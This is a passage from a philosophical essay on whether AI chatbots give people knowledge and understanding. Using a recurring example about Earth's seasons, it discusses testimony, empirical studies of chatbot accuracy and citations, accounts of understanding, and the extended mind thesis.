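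Hila's argument adds the prediction that if answers are reliably correct, people will have less incentive to understand them. If enough people stop trying, fewer of a society's beliefs will rest on reasons that anyone has examined. This could happen even while the answers keep improving.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, also worry about people who stop evaluating. They use "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and the user gets "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". A reader given a single fluent answer no longer has documents to compare. Quattrociocchi et al. argue that adding search to a chatbot doesn't cure this, and that the system becomes "more convincing rather than more knowing".

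*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments behind the term. Six models rated 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against fixed criteria. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable. Two models rated about a third of these unreliable, and the models were especially likely to do so when the site was right-leaning.

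The models lost little accuracy when the researchers then gave them only a site's web address. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, against 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, against 0.79. People and models also prioritized different criteria when they followed the same procedure for rating sites. Loru and colleagues conclude that the models may be relying on associations between words where an expert would apply standards.

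The finding about web addresses is less damning than it seems, because someone who recognises a respected newspaper's name can also rate it without reading today's front page, and reputation is a reasonable thing to go by. The bigger gap is that the experiments measured how models judge news sites, while Epistemia is supposed to affect users. To show this, researchers would have to observe people accepting plausible answers that they would once have checked.

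### What happened when the systems began to cite sources

The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, in late 2025 and again in early 2026 at the request of the New York Times. It used more than 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. One AI model judged whether each summary had answered correctly, and another judged whether the cited pages supported each sentence. According to The Decoder, the summaries were right 85 percent of the time when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91 percent with Gemini 3.

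The newer system got more of these hard questions right, which counts against the idea that search only makes a system more convincing. The 60 percent in Ana's example is probably too low for obscure facts that a search can find. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that the system still doesn't *know* anything, but for Ana's purposes it matters more that its answers are usually true.

The citations got worse, however. With Gemini 2, the linked pages failed to fully support 37 percent of the correct answers, and with Gemini 3 the figure was 56 percent. Only 39 percent of the Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported. Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most common sources. If a cited page supports a correct answer only 44 percent of the time, and the other assumptions stay the same, a failed check on an obscure topic lowers Ana's confidence in the answer from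 60 percent to 48 percent, instead of to 14 percent as before, so she can no longer learn much from it.

Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that the questions weren't typical of real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the original questions are within about 3 percentage points of their scores on a version with corrected answers. Oumi's measure of support was strict, since a summary failed if it had one unsupported sentence, even a true one. Google's system may also have read more of the cited pages than Oumi could see.

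Correct answers give people less reason to check, and poor citations make checking more work, so both changes add to the concerns of Hila and of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. But Oumi counted sentences and links, and didn't measure whether anyone clicked the links.

### Whether epistemology needs new categories

Some philosophers think the difficulty of fitting chatbots into old categories is a sign that the categories are out of date. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds problems with classifying beliefs from chatbots as either instrument-based or testimony-based, and proposes a classification that no longer depends on the chatbot's properties.

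In *Epistemology of Generative AI*, Levin (2026) proposes a bigger change, a third way of producing knowledge besides symbolic reasoning and the statistical recombination of text. In a conventional computer, he argues, symbols get their meaning from the people who use them. A neural network turns each word into a long list of numbers, which gives its position in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the position itself carries meaning. Random points in 768 dimensions, unlike those in three, nearly all lie at almost the same distance from the centre. They are also roughly equidistant from each other, so closeness is not very informative and direction matters more. Levin calls what a model does in this space "navigational knowledge".

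Levin may be right about how the models work, but that wouldn't change Ana's situation. Mercury and infrared thermometers work on different physical principles, and nobody needs two senses of "knows" for the people who read them. Levin could answer that nobody can say when to rely on the models without an account of how they work, and he does think they can't be used responsibly in science or education until someone supplies one. But doctors didn't need to know how aspirin works to rely on it, because they had good evidence that it worked.

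Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, argues against revising the concepts. He accepts that chatbots probably aren't testifiers, but suggests treating them *as if* they were when that helps to answer a question. For example, someone faced with two chatbots that disagree can use what philosophers have written about laypeople choosing between two experts. He thinks new definitions do little to help with such questions. His method depends on chatbots resembling testifiers in the ways that matter, and Ana's example shows one way in which they may not. People's trust in a human expert carries over to new questions because an expert who answers one question well is usually decent on closely related ones. Magnus ran into trouble with the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis by assuming the same of ChatGPT. Bell's approach can handle this if its users keep track of the differences as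 well as the similarities.

### What has changed about "knows"

Of the five kinds of change, the evidence supports a change in the test. Before chatbots, someone who wrote like a physicist had usually learned some physics, and someone who cited a source had usually looked at it, so both were decent reasons to believe a stranger. Magnus points out that chatbots break the link between fluent style and expertise, and Oumi's figures suggest that a citation is now weaker evidence of what the source contains.

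The concept of knowing looks the same as before. Ana in B has to meet the same conditions as a pupil in 1985 who read about the tilt in an unsigned leaflet. She probably does know that it causes winter, given how reliable chatbots are on school science, as long as she has some reason to trust them on it. There is no sign of a higher standard either. The advice to check a chatbot's obscure answers would apply to any source that's often wrong on obscure topics. If Hila's prediction came true, how much people value having reasons would change, but none of these studies has measured that.

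Generative AI challenges the meaning of "testimony" more than the meaning of "knows". Millions of people now believe things because of sentences that nobody asserted, and English has no settled word for this way of forming beliefs.

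## Understanding an explanation that AI wrote

Ana in version B probably knows that the tilt of Earth's axis makes winters cold, but she can't tell her friend when winter falls in Australia. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, has given one of the most detailed accounts of what someone like her lacks.

### Hills's six abilities

In *Understanding Why* (2015), Hills argues that understanding why winters are cold begins with two beliefs: that they are cold, and that the tilt is the reason. The person must also have the link between the tilt and the cold under her control, so that she can use it in her own thinking when she chooses. Hills breaks this control down into six abilities, which a person who understands can exercise in the right circumstances. Ana would do as follows:

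| Ability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why winters are cold | Not tried | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Explain it in her own words | No | No | Yes | With the chatbot |
| Reason from the tilt: this hemisphere is leaning away from the Sun, so it's winter here | No | Yes | Yes | With the chatbot |
| Reason from something similar: that planet's axis is upright, so it has hardly any seasons | No | No | Yes | With the chatbot |
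| Supply the reason: it's winter because this hemisphere is leaning away | No | Yes | Yes | With the chatbot |
| Supply the reason for something similar: snow melts sooner on south-facing slopes in the Alps because sunlight strikes them more squarely | No | No | Yes | With the chatbot |

In A, Ana has neither the belief about the tilt nor the abilities. In B, she has memorised a sentence linking the tilt to winter, and she can get from either one to the other, but she fails on new cases. If the friend asked about the snow, she would probably say "because of the tilt", and she'd be wrong, since the tilt is the same for the north and south sides of a mountain. She may not even have followed the page, since she could have taken "tilted toward" to mean "closer to".

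Everyone knows some things this way. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* gives the example of a person who knows that Bach wrote fugues but has no idea what makes a piece of music a fugue. She could still win a point in a quiz with that fact, as IBM's Watson computer did with similar facts.

In D, Ana passes every test while the chatbot is open, so Hills's verdict on her depends on whether "the right circumstances" can include an open chatbot.

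### Whether anyone can hand understanding over

If understanding consists of abilities, there is a short argument that no chatbot can give it to anyone:

1. To understand why something is so is to have certain abilities.
2. Telling people things doesn't give them abilities.
3. So telling people why something is so doesn't make them understand it.
4. All that a chatbot's page can do is tell people things.
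5. So a chatbot's page doesn't make anyone understand.

Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates the second premise with football. You can follow all of someone's advice about taking a penalty and trust them completely, but you won't learn to score until you kick the ball. Boyd (2015), in *Testifying Understanding*, collects other statements of the argument, though he rejects it. One is Duncan Pritchard's story of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy has the right answer but no idea how wiring could start a fire. Another is from Linda Zagzebski, who thinks the most a good teacher can do is recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it.

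The argument applies to textbooks, lectures and letters from Einstein as much as to chatbots. The dispute about whether chatbots can testify therefore matters less for understanding than for knowledge, because Ana would have the same work to do even if the chatbot met every condition on a proper speaker.

Malfatti adds that a speaker doesn't have to understand the phenomenon she explains. She imagines a science teacher, Lilith, who privately denies climate change but reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science, and teaches them faithfully because she thinks that's her job. Malfatti argues that Lilith's students can come to understand why the planet is warming even though she doesn't, as long as she understands the theory she is teaching. A chatbot might fail even that condition. But people can learn from a printed report,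 which has no understanding, because its writers understood the subject. Something similar is true, less directly, of a chatbot's page on the seasons, because its training text includes many explanations by people who understood them.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

Some philosophers reject the first premise. Reductionists hold that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and nearly everyone agrees that telling people things can give them knowledge. Hannon's *Recent Work in the Epistemology of Understanding* traces reductionism to Aristotle and names twelve recent defenders and fifteen opponents, so neither side has a consensus.

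On the simplest version, Ana understands why winters are cold if she knows that the tilt explains it. That looks far too generous, because in B she seems to know this. Khalifa's *EMU Defended* answers a similar objection from the philosopher Mark Newman. A woman has memorised that the difference in air pressure above and below a wing explains why an aeroplane can fly, but she can't answer questions about hang-gliders or helicopters. Khalifa replies that she differs in degree from a person who can answer. She doesn't know that a pressure difference also keeps a hang-glider up, and she knows the connection between pressure and flight in less detail.

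However, Ana in C can answer questions she has never considered. She worked out why snow melts first on a south-facing slope only when the friend asked. Khalifa allows for this, since he says that knowing a correct explanation involves reliable abilities, such as telling good explanations from bad ones. He and Hills therefore agree on nearly everything about Ana, but they disagree about whether to call her abilities part of her knowledge or an addition to it.

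Paulina Sliwa argues in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that knowing is both necessary and sufficient for understanding. Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding* sets out and criticises her later view, that understanding why something is so takes enough knowledge of why it is so, and that the context determines how much is enough. For example, if a doctor and someone without medical training learn that a friend died of lung cancer, "small cell carcinoma", the doctor understands the death better because she knows enough to rule out possibilities that the other person can't name. So on Sliwa's view, telling can pass on understanding to a hearer who has the right background.

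Sliwa's best evidence is that "I understand why Stalin was evil, and I don't know why Stalin was evil" sounds like a contradiction. Palmira replies that people merely presuppose that understanding and knowing are the same, and may be wrong. There is linguistic evidence on the other side too, since Hannon notes that French, German and several other languages also have separate verbs for the two. Palmira's main objection is that Sliwa's account leads to an endless regress, because to rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know enough about the context, which means ruling out further possibilities. I don't think most readers will find this fatal, because a doctor's training makes her think of the right diseases, and that is neither luck nor extra knowledge about the conversation she is having.

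In *Understanding Why, Knowing Why, and Cognitive Achievements*, Lawler draws the line between knowing and understanding differently. A person can know that the tilt is the cause without being able to answer "What does that have to do with it?" To understand, she also needs information about how the cause produces the effect. Lawler argues that people can learn at least some of these fuller explanations just by hearing them. Ana's page gives one, about the low Sun and the short days. If Ana in B has taken it in, rather than only memorising "because of the tilt", she may meet Lawler's minimum for understanding without passing Hills's tests on new cases.

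This makes B less uniform than it looked. A reductionist can say that Ana understands a little if she remembers the word "tilt" and more if she remembers the low Sun, and that a chatbot could add to her understanding a paragraph at a time. Even a simplified page can help. In an example from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, a second-grader thinks that humans descended from apes. Strictly, humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that wasn't an ape, but the child has some grasp of evolution and is better off than one who thinks that humans never evolved. If understanding comes in degrees like this, whether AI gives people understanding depends on how much they already understand and how much they need to.

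### Easy things to understand

Boyd accepts that understanding involves grasping, and that one person can't do another's grasping, but he replies that for easy things the hearer grasps the point as soon as they take in the words. Someone told that a shop is shut because it's a public holiday understands why immediately. Other things are easy only for some people. In his example, a baseball pitcher deliberately lets a dangerous hitter walk to first base. A fan who hears that the next batter is weak sees the point at once, but someone who has never watched a game doesn't. Stephen Grimm makes a similar point in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019), where he argues that passing on knowledge, understanding or know-how is sometimes easy and sometimes hard.

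Boyd leaves open whether people can get difficult understanding from testimony. The seasons are fairly difficult to understand for anyone who starts out thinking that Earth's distance from the Sun causes them, but easy for a sailor who has spent years measuring the height of the noon Sun.

Chatbots could move this boundary, because they can fit an explanation to the person who asks. A textbook gives every reader the same explanation, but Ana can tell the chatbot that she's lost at "tilted" and ask it to start with a torch shining on a table. If it breaks the explanation into steps that are each easy for her, she may learn by being told what she would otherwise have had to work out. This has a limit, because a person can agree with every line of an explanation, as can happen in a mathematics lecture, and still not see why the result had to come out that way. They also have to grasp how the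 steps fit together.

### What an explanation can start

Even if Hills is right that nobody can hand over the abilities, the argument against AI text proves little, because reading a page can lead someone to develop them. Teachers rely on this. In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo discusses how people learn by explaining things, sometimes without any new information. Michelene Chi and colleagues tested a version of this in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). They gave American eighth-graders a text about how blood circulates. Some explained each sentence to themselves, and the others read the text twice. Those who explained learned more from the same text.

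So the same page can leave one reader in B and take another to C, depending on what the reader does next. Ana could close the chat and try to explain the January question to her sister. Asking the chatbot for the answer would be quicker but would teach her less.

### Right explanations from unreliable sources

The choice between Hills and the reductionists matters most when the chatbot is unreliable. Hills thinks people can understand things they don't know. She imagines that you read a history book, conclude that Napoleon was a great general, and can explain why, and can do the same for Wellington. A history teacher whom you have every reason to trust then tells you that Napoleon wasn't a great general. The teacher is prejudiced, but you don't know that, and you ignore him. Hills says you still understand why Napoleon was a great general, but you don't *know* why, because you disregarded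 good evidence against it. Hannon doesn't share the intuition, and he points out that Hills herself admits that "You understand why p but you do not know why p" sounds wrong.

Now suppose Ana asks why the harbour of an obscure medieval port silted up. The chatbot answers such questions correctly 60 percent of the time, and its answer here is correct. She works through it until she could pass all six tests. On Hills's view she understands why the harbour silted up, even though the chatbot is too unreliable to give her knowledge. Reductionists who agree that it is too unreliable have to say that she only thinks she understands.

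Working through an explanation often reveals its errors. Ana sees that the distance theory of the seasons is wrong as soon as she thinks about Australia. But an explanation of a single event in one medieval town can be tested on few other cases, and a false one can still be coherent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes what Grimm calls "subjective understanding", in which a person sees how a set of claims fit together whether or not they are true. Someone who has studied a wrong but coherent answer from a chatbot has only this, and to them it feels the same as real understanding.

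### The feeling of understanding

In the 1960s, the philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a poor explanation can satisfy the person who asked for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports his warning and adds that conspiracy theorists often have a rich sense that everything makes sense. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Khalifa explains the "aha" moment as a belief that you know why something is so, which can be false like any other belief. People already talk as if they accept this, as when a student who gets a bad grade says that she *thought* she understood the subject.

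In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured how often such beliefs are mistaken. Participants, mostly students, rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote out, step by step, how a few of these devices work, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further when they tried to answer a probing question, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forward. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

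Across twelve studies, Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion is strongest for explanations. People's ratings of their own knowledge dropped much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films and for procedures such as baking biscuits. Ratings for natural phenomena dropped much as they did for devices. The illusion was also greater for devices with more of their parts visible. They suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

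A chatbot's page is an even better prop than a zip, since it contains the explanation itself. Near the end of the experiments, participants were in a position similar to Ana's in B. They read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again, and their ratings went up. Some of that rise was deserved, because they had learned something. Ana in B is also likely to feel better informed than before, but she can't tell from that feeling whether she could answer the question about the snow.

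Sloman and Rabb (2016), in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, found that people can feel they understand something better without seeing an explanation of it. They described invented natural phenomena to participants, such as a newly discovered rock that glows, and asked how well they understood them. Participants gave themselves higher ratings when told that scientists had explained the phenomenon than when told that they hadn't, although neither description included an explanation. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. It seems to depend on thinking that you could get the explanation, and a person with a chatbot can think that about almost anything.

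### Illusions in scientific research

In *Artificial Intelligence and Illusions of Understanding in Scientific Research* (Nature, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett applied these findings to scientists. They reviewed what researchers hope to use AI for and identified four roles. As an "Oracle", AI searches and summarises the literature; as a "Surrogate", it generates data that would be hard to collect, for instance by answering surveys in place of people; as a "Quant", it analyses datasets too large for humans; and as an "Arbiter", it judges papers and grant applications.

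Messeri and Crockett think scientists who trust AI in these roles could fall for three illusions:

- **Explanatory depth**, in which they think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because the AI models or predicts it well.
- **Exploratory breadth**, in which they think they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- **Objectivity**, in which they think an AI tool has no standpoint, or represents all of them, when it carries the standpoints of its makers and its training data.

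They also worry that these illusions will hide a narrowing of science, as AI favours certain questions and methods and replaces people with different backgrounds. They extended research on human psychology to a new setting and didn't run an experiment.

The best evidence since then is on the breadth of research, and it is mixed. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million natural science papers in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by about 5 percent with the adoption of AI, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, found that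 researchers who took up LLMs cited a wider variety of work, including more books and more papers that few others cite. The two findings are compatible because Hao and colleagues measured what scientists study, using decades of data that include a lot of machine learning from before chatbots, while Kusumegi and colleagues measured what scientists cite. Neither team asked scientists how broad they thought their research was, so the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found doesn't show that scientists have an illusion of breadth.

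Loru and colleagues found a slant in how models rated news sites. This supports half of the claim about objectivity, but it doesn't show whether researchers who use such models think the models are neutral.

The closest evidence I would point to on explanatory depth comes from ordinary users. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from LLMs and asked how likely each was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answers better. Trusting an answer too much isn't quite the same as wrongly believing you understand it, but a reader who has just finished a long, convincing explanation may do both.

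### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Scientists mostly work in teams, and a team can know far more than any of its members. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had more than 5,000 authors, and none of them could have explained every part of the detectors, the software and the statistics. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, takes two accounts of such cases from a paper by Boyd. On the deflationary account, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on its members' understanding, so the physicists could understand their result together even though none of them understands all of it.

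One point in favour of the inflationary account is that the physicists as a group can do much of what Hills requires. If they are asked a new question about a faulty sensor, one of them will know about the sensor and another how the fault would affect the final figure. A sceptic can answer that the group is just many people who each understand a part, plus a few who understand the whole in outline, and that they are good at talking to each other. If understanding comes in degrees, an outline is some understanding of the whole, and there may be little that the group understands but no member does.

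DuVall argues that an LLM can't contribute to a group's understanding as a member, on either the deflationary or the inflationary account. The deflationary account would require the LLM to understand things itself, and DuVall denies that it does. The inflationary account requires members to recognise that they depend on one another. This requirement seems too strict if it applies to every member, since a new technician may not know who uses her measurements.

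Suppose that a team's statistician leaves and a chatbot does the analysis from then on. The results may be just as good, and each of the remaining researchers understands as much as before. On the deflationary account, a large team has lost almost nothing. On the inflationary account, it may have lost a lot, because when a strange result turns up, nobody can say why the analysis came out as it did. The team might not notice this loss. If people feel that they understand something because somebody else does, as Sloman and Rabb found, the researchers could go on feeling that they understand the analysis after the statistician has left.

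### How often people stop at version B

On all of these accounts, Ana's understanding depends on what she believes, what she can do and how she acquired those beliefs and abilities. It doesn't matter in itself that a chatbot wrote the page. If she had memorised the same page from a leaflet in 1985, Hills would say she didn't understand, and Lawler might say she understood a little. So AI doesn't seem to have changed what understanding is, except perhaps in version D, where people disagree about whether the chatbot's help should count as hers.

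Generative AI may well change how many people understand things, with effects in both directions. Someone passing on an explanation used to have to put at least some of it into her own words, but a chatbot can now do that for her. It can also answer a friend's follow-up questions, which might otherwise have made her reread the explanation and think. On the other hand, she can ask it about the exact point where she's stuck, at any hour and without embarrassment, or have it write new questions to test her. Experiments on learning with AI have found both gains and losses, depending on how students use it.

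A larger share of people could also stop at B even as more people get to C. Suppose that of every 1,000 people who wonder why winters are cold, 100 used to look it up, and 40 of those worked at it until they understood. Now 600 ask a chatbot, and 60 of them do that work. The share who stop early has risen from 60 percent to 90 percent, but 20 more people understand the seasons. If only 30 of the 600 had done the work, 10 fewer people would understand than before. A survey that asked people whether they use chatbots to explain things would give the same result in both cases.

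## Whether a person and an AI can understand together

In version D, Ana reliably answers new questions about the seasons as long as the chatbot is open. If understanding why winters are cold is a set of abilities, as Hills thinks, those abilities could belong to the chatbot, to Ana, or to the two of them as a pair. The best-known argument for counting a tool's work as its user's own uses the example of a man with a notebook.

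### Otto's notebook

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, in which he writes down whatever he learns. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The Extended Mind* that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. The general view that a tool can be part of a person's mind under certain conditions is called the extended mind thesis.

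The argument depends on how beliefs explain actions. We explain Inga's walk by saying that she wanted to see the exhibition and believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and the same explanation works for Otto. If we said instead that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook, we would have to add the notebook to the explanation of nearly everything he does. Clark and Chalmers think this is as pointless as explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her memory. They also imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. The twin walks to 51st Street, and only the notebook can explain the difference.

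Clark and Chalmers make a similar claim about thinking, using the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit into slots. Turning a shape by pressing a button takes about 0.3 seconds, and turning it in the imagination takes about one second. The researchers David Kirsh and Paul Maglio found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers propose a test that later writers named the parity principle. If we would call a process thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also call it thinking when a button and a screen do part of it.

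The philosopher Brie Gertler, who disputes Clark and Chalmers's conclusion about belief, separates their claim about processing from their claim about beliefs and calls the claim about beliefs more contentious. Ana's case is mostly about processing, because she needs answers to questions nobody has asked her before, whereas Otto needs an address he has already written down.

### Four conditions

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook such a clear case:

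1. When the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. When he finds something in it, he automatically accepts it.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They call the fourth condition arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

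In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several of these conditions, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. Many people now fit that description. But the first condition is still demanding, because they say that a person who sometimes just answers "I don't know" has a weaker claim to what is in her files. To meet it, Ana would have to consult the chatbot almost every time the seasons came up.

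The second condition is easier to meet. Typing a question is slower than remembering, but they allow for slowness, since they hold that Inga's friend Lucy still believes what she can recall even though her memory works inefficiently. If Ana needs five attempts to get a usable answer, though, she is more like someone who struggles to remember, with mixed results, and they are reluctant to say that such a person has the belief.

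A chatbot fails the fourth condition because it composes its answer about January when Ana asks, so she can't have accepted that answer earlier. But without that condition, Ana might already believe whatever the chatbot would tell her, including the tilt of Uranus, before she had ever wondered about it. Clark and Chalmers do allow one person to be part of another's mind, even though people also compose their replies afresh. Their example is the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names and relied on his wife to supply them. But those names stayed the same from year to year, while a chatbot may give Ana a different explanation tomorrow.

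So it is hard to argue that a chatbot stores Ana's beliefs, but easier to argue that it does some of her thinking, because a person can do a calculation without already accepting its result.

The third condition, automatic acceptance, causes the most trouble. Psychologists use "cognitive offloading" for using something outside the head to do mental work one would otherwise do oneself, and New Scientist reports that generative AI has "supercharged" old worries about it. Critics fear the user who accepts whatever the chatbot returns. Under this condition, the chatbot becomes less a part of Ana's mind if she follows the critics' advice, opening the links and comparing the answer with what she already knows, and more a part of it if she is careless.

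Defenders can point out that people also accept their own memories automatically, except where they have learned not to. Someone who is bad with names hesitates over names but trusts her memory for faces. Clark and Chalmers allow that this kind of reliance on another person may be limited to specific domains, as when a regular customer relies on a waiter to know his favourite meals. Ana could similarly trust the chatbot automatically on school science but check what it tells her about medieval ports. This is a good defence if she can tell which answers need checking, but that is easier with her own memory, because an unreliable memory often feels uncertain.

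Clark returned to the subject in 2025 with *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, which argues that recognising how naturally people build outside resources into their thinking should change how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. If he's right, Ana's reliance on a combination in D is not a worry in itself, since people nearly always rely on one, but it does matter whether the combination is a good one.

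### Digital Andy

Clark has also helped to examine whether a chatbot could have an extended mind of its own. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a system that combines an OpenAI language model with a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, a separate program finds the most relevant passages and sends them to the model with the question. The model could answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only with the database, and only when the program searched it paragraph by paragraph.

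The database is a lot like Otto's notebook, but the paper concludes that Digital Andy is probably not an extended system, because Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the model only receives what another program has picked out for it. This is the view of the lead author, Paul Smart, and the three authors disagree about how much it matters. The paper adds that newer chatbots can start their own searches, which would remove the difficulty.

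Ana passes this test because she is the one who asks. She would be closer to Digital Andy if her phone listened to the conversation and displayed an answer before she thought to look for one.

The model in the paper could answer some questions about Clark's philosophy without the database, presumably because his work was in its training text. So Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga starts using a notebook although she already remembers the address. They see no reason why the notebook should count for less just because she could have managed without it, provided she really uses what she reads. By the same reasoning, if Ana in C asks the chatbot out of habit, the chatbot could be as much a part of her thinking on that occasion as it is in D. The extended mind thesis is about the process a person uses, and it doesn't by itself distinguish someone who needs the tool from someone who doesn't.

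### Midtended cognition

Some philosophers think generative AI calls for a category of its own. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) begins with a conversation about the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. A speaker is trying to say what is excessive about his writing but can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", which is the word she wanted, and she makes it part of her own sentence.

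Generative AI can now do what the colleague did. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the result "midtended" cognition (a term from *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros 2024). It falls between intended acts, which come from within the person, and extended ones, in which the person works through a tool. By their definition, midtention occurs when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how someone intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result.

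They think Otto's conditions don't fit these cases because a notebook, like a potter's clay, is passive, and all the purposes come from the person using it. With generative AI, they write, it's as if the clay had begun to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. They don't want to treat the AI as a partner either, because they don't think it is an autonomous agent.

Whether a case is midtended depends partly on how finely the two contributions are mixed. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call an exchange of whole texts, pictures or paragraphs conversation, and they include ordinary use of ChatGPT in that category. Midtention starts at a finer scale, such as single words that a system suggests while the person is writing. So if Ana types a question in D and gets a page back, she isn't engaged in midtended cognition. She would be if she were writing to her friend herself, with the system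 suggesting the next few words as she went, and she accepted the ones that matched what she meant.

Their category is useful for thinking about authorship, but it doesn't settle whether Ana understands. They define it for activities that produce something, like writing and drawing, which they distinguish from understanding and judging. The speaker who accepted "abstruse" already had an opinion of Deleuze that the word fitted. Ana might accept "because the Sun is lower in the sky" for the same reason, or because it sounded right. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may adopt a suggestion out of laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the AI's. They also imagine a diner hesitating over a wine list when his smart glasses whisper the name of a wine. He may feel that it was the wine he wanted, although the producer paid for the suggestion. A sense of authorship is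 therefore about as unreliable as the feeling of understanding.

### Whether a cause is a part

The standard objection to the extended mind, associated with the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, is that one thing can affect another constantly without being part of it. Clark and Chalmers describe how fish swim efficiently by using eddies in the water, some of which they make with their tails. They call the fish and the eddies together a single swimming machine. A critic can accept their account of how fish swim and still deny that the water is part of the fish.

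Critics who think this way usually hold that cognition is embedded, meaning that tools affect a person's thinking but the thinking happens inside the person. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes the disagreement as being over whether some of the environment is literally part of the mind.

Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never argued from the connection alone. They count the notebook as part of Otto's mind because its entries do for him what beliefs do for Inga, which the reliable connection makes possible. They challenge opponents to find a difference between Otto and Inga that matters, and opponents can't simply cite the notebook's being outside the head, because whether that matters is the point in dispute. Adams and Aizawa accept the challenge and look for a mark of the cognitive, a feature that real thinking has and notebooks lack.

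Cassinadri (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Technology-Education Tension*, points out that nobody has agreed on such a mark and that several philosophers think the extended and embedded views predict the same observations. If they're right, no experiment on Ana could show whether the chatbot is part of her mind. People would have to choose between the views on other grounds, such as which explains her behaviour more simply.

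Even without this objection, the parity principle may not support saying that Ana understands in some forms of version D. Suppose the chatbot were inside her head. Her friend asks how Earth can be nearest the Sun in January, an unfamiliar voice in her mind recites the correct explanation, and she repeats it. Most people would hesitate to say that she understood. If so, the principle gives us no reason to say that she understands when she reads the same words off a screen.

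### Pritchard on tools and character

The philosopher Keith Lehrer invented a similar case. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp that gives him thoughts about the temperature. He accepts these thoughts without wondering where they come from. They are reliably true and inside his head, yet Lehrer and many others say he doesn't know the temperature.

Duncan Pritchard thinks that in cases like this the tool isn't integrated into the person's cognitive character. As Cassinadri sets out his view, cognitive character has three layers: faculties people are born with, such as memory; abilities they acquire, such as arithmetic; and intellectual virtues they develop, such as curiosity, open-mindedness and tenacity, which guide how they use everything else. A tool can become part of this character only if the person takes a highly active part in using it. Mr Truetemp takes no active part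 in using his device, and he wouldn't notice if it went wrong. If he found out about it and spent a year checking it against thermometers, it would be much more plausible that he knew the temperature.

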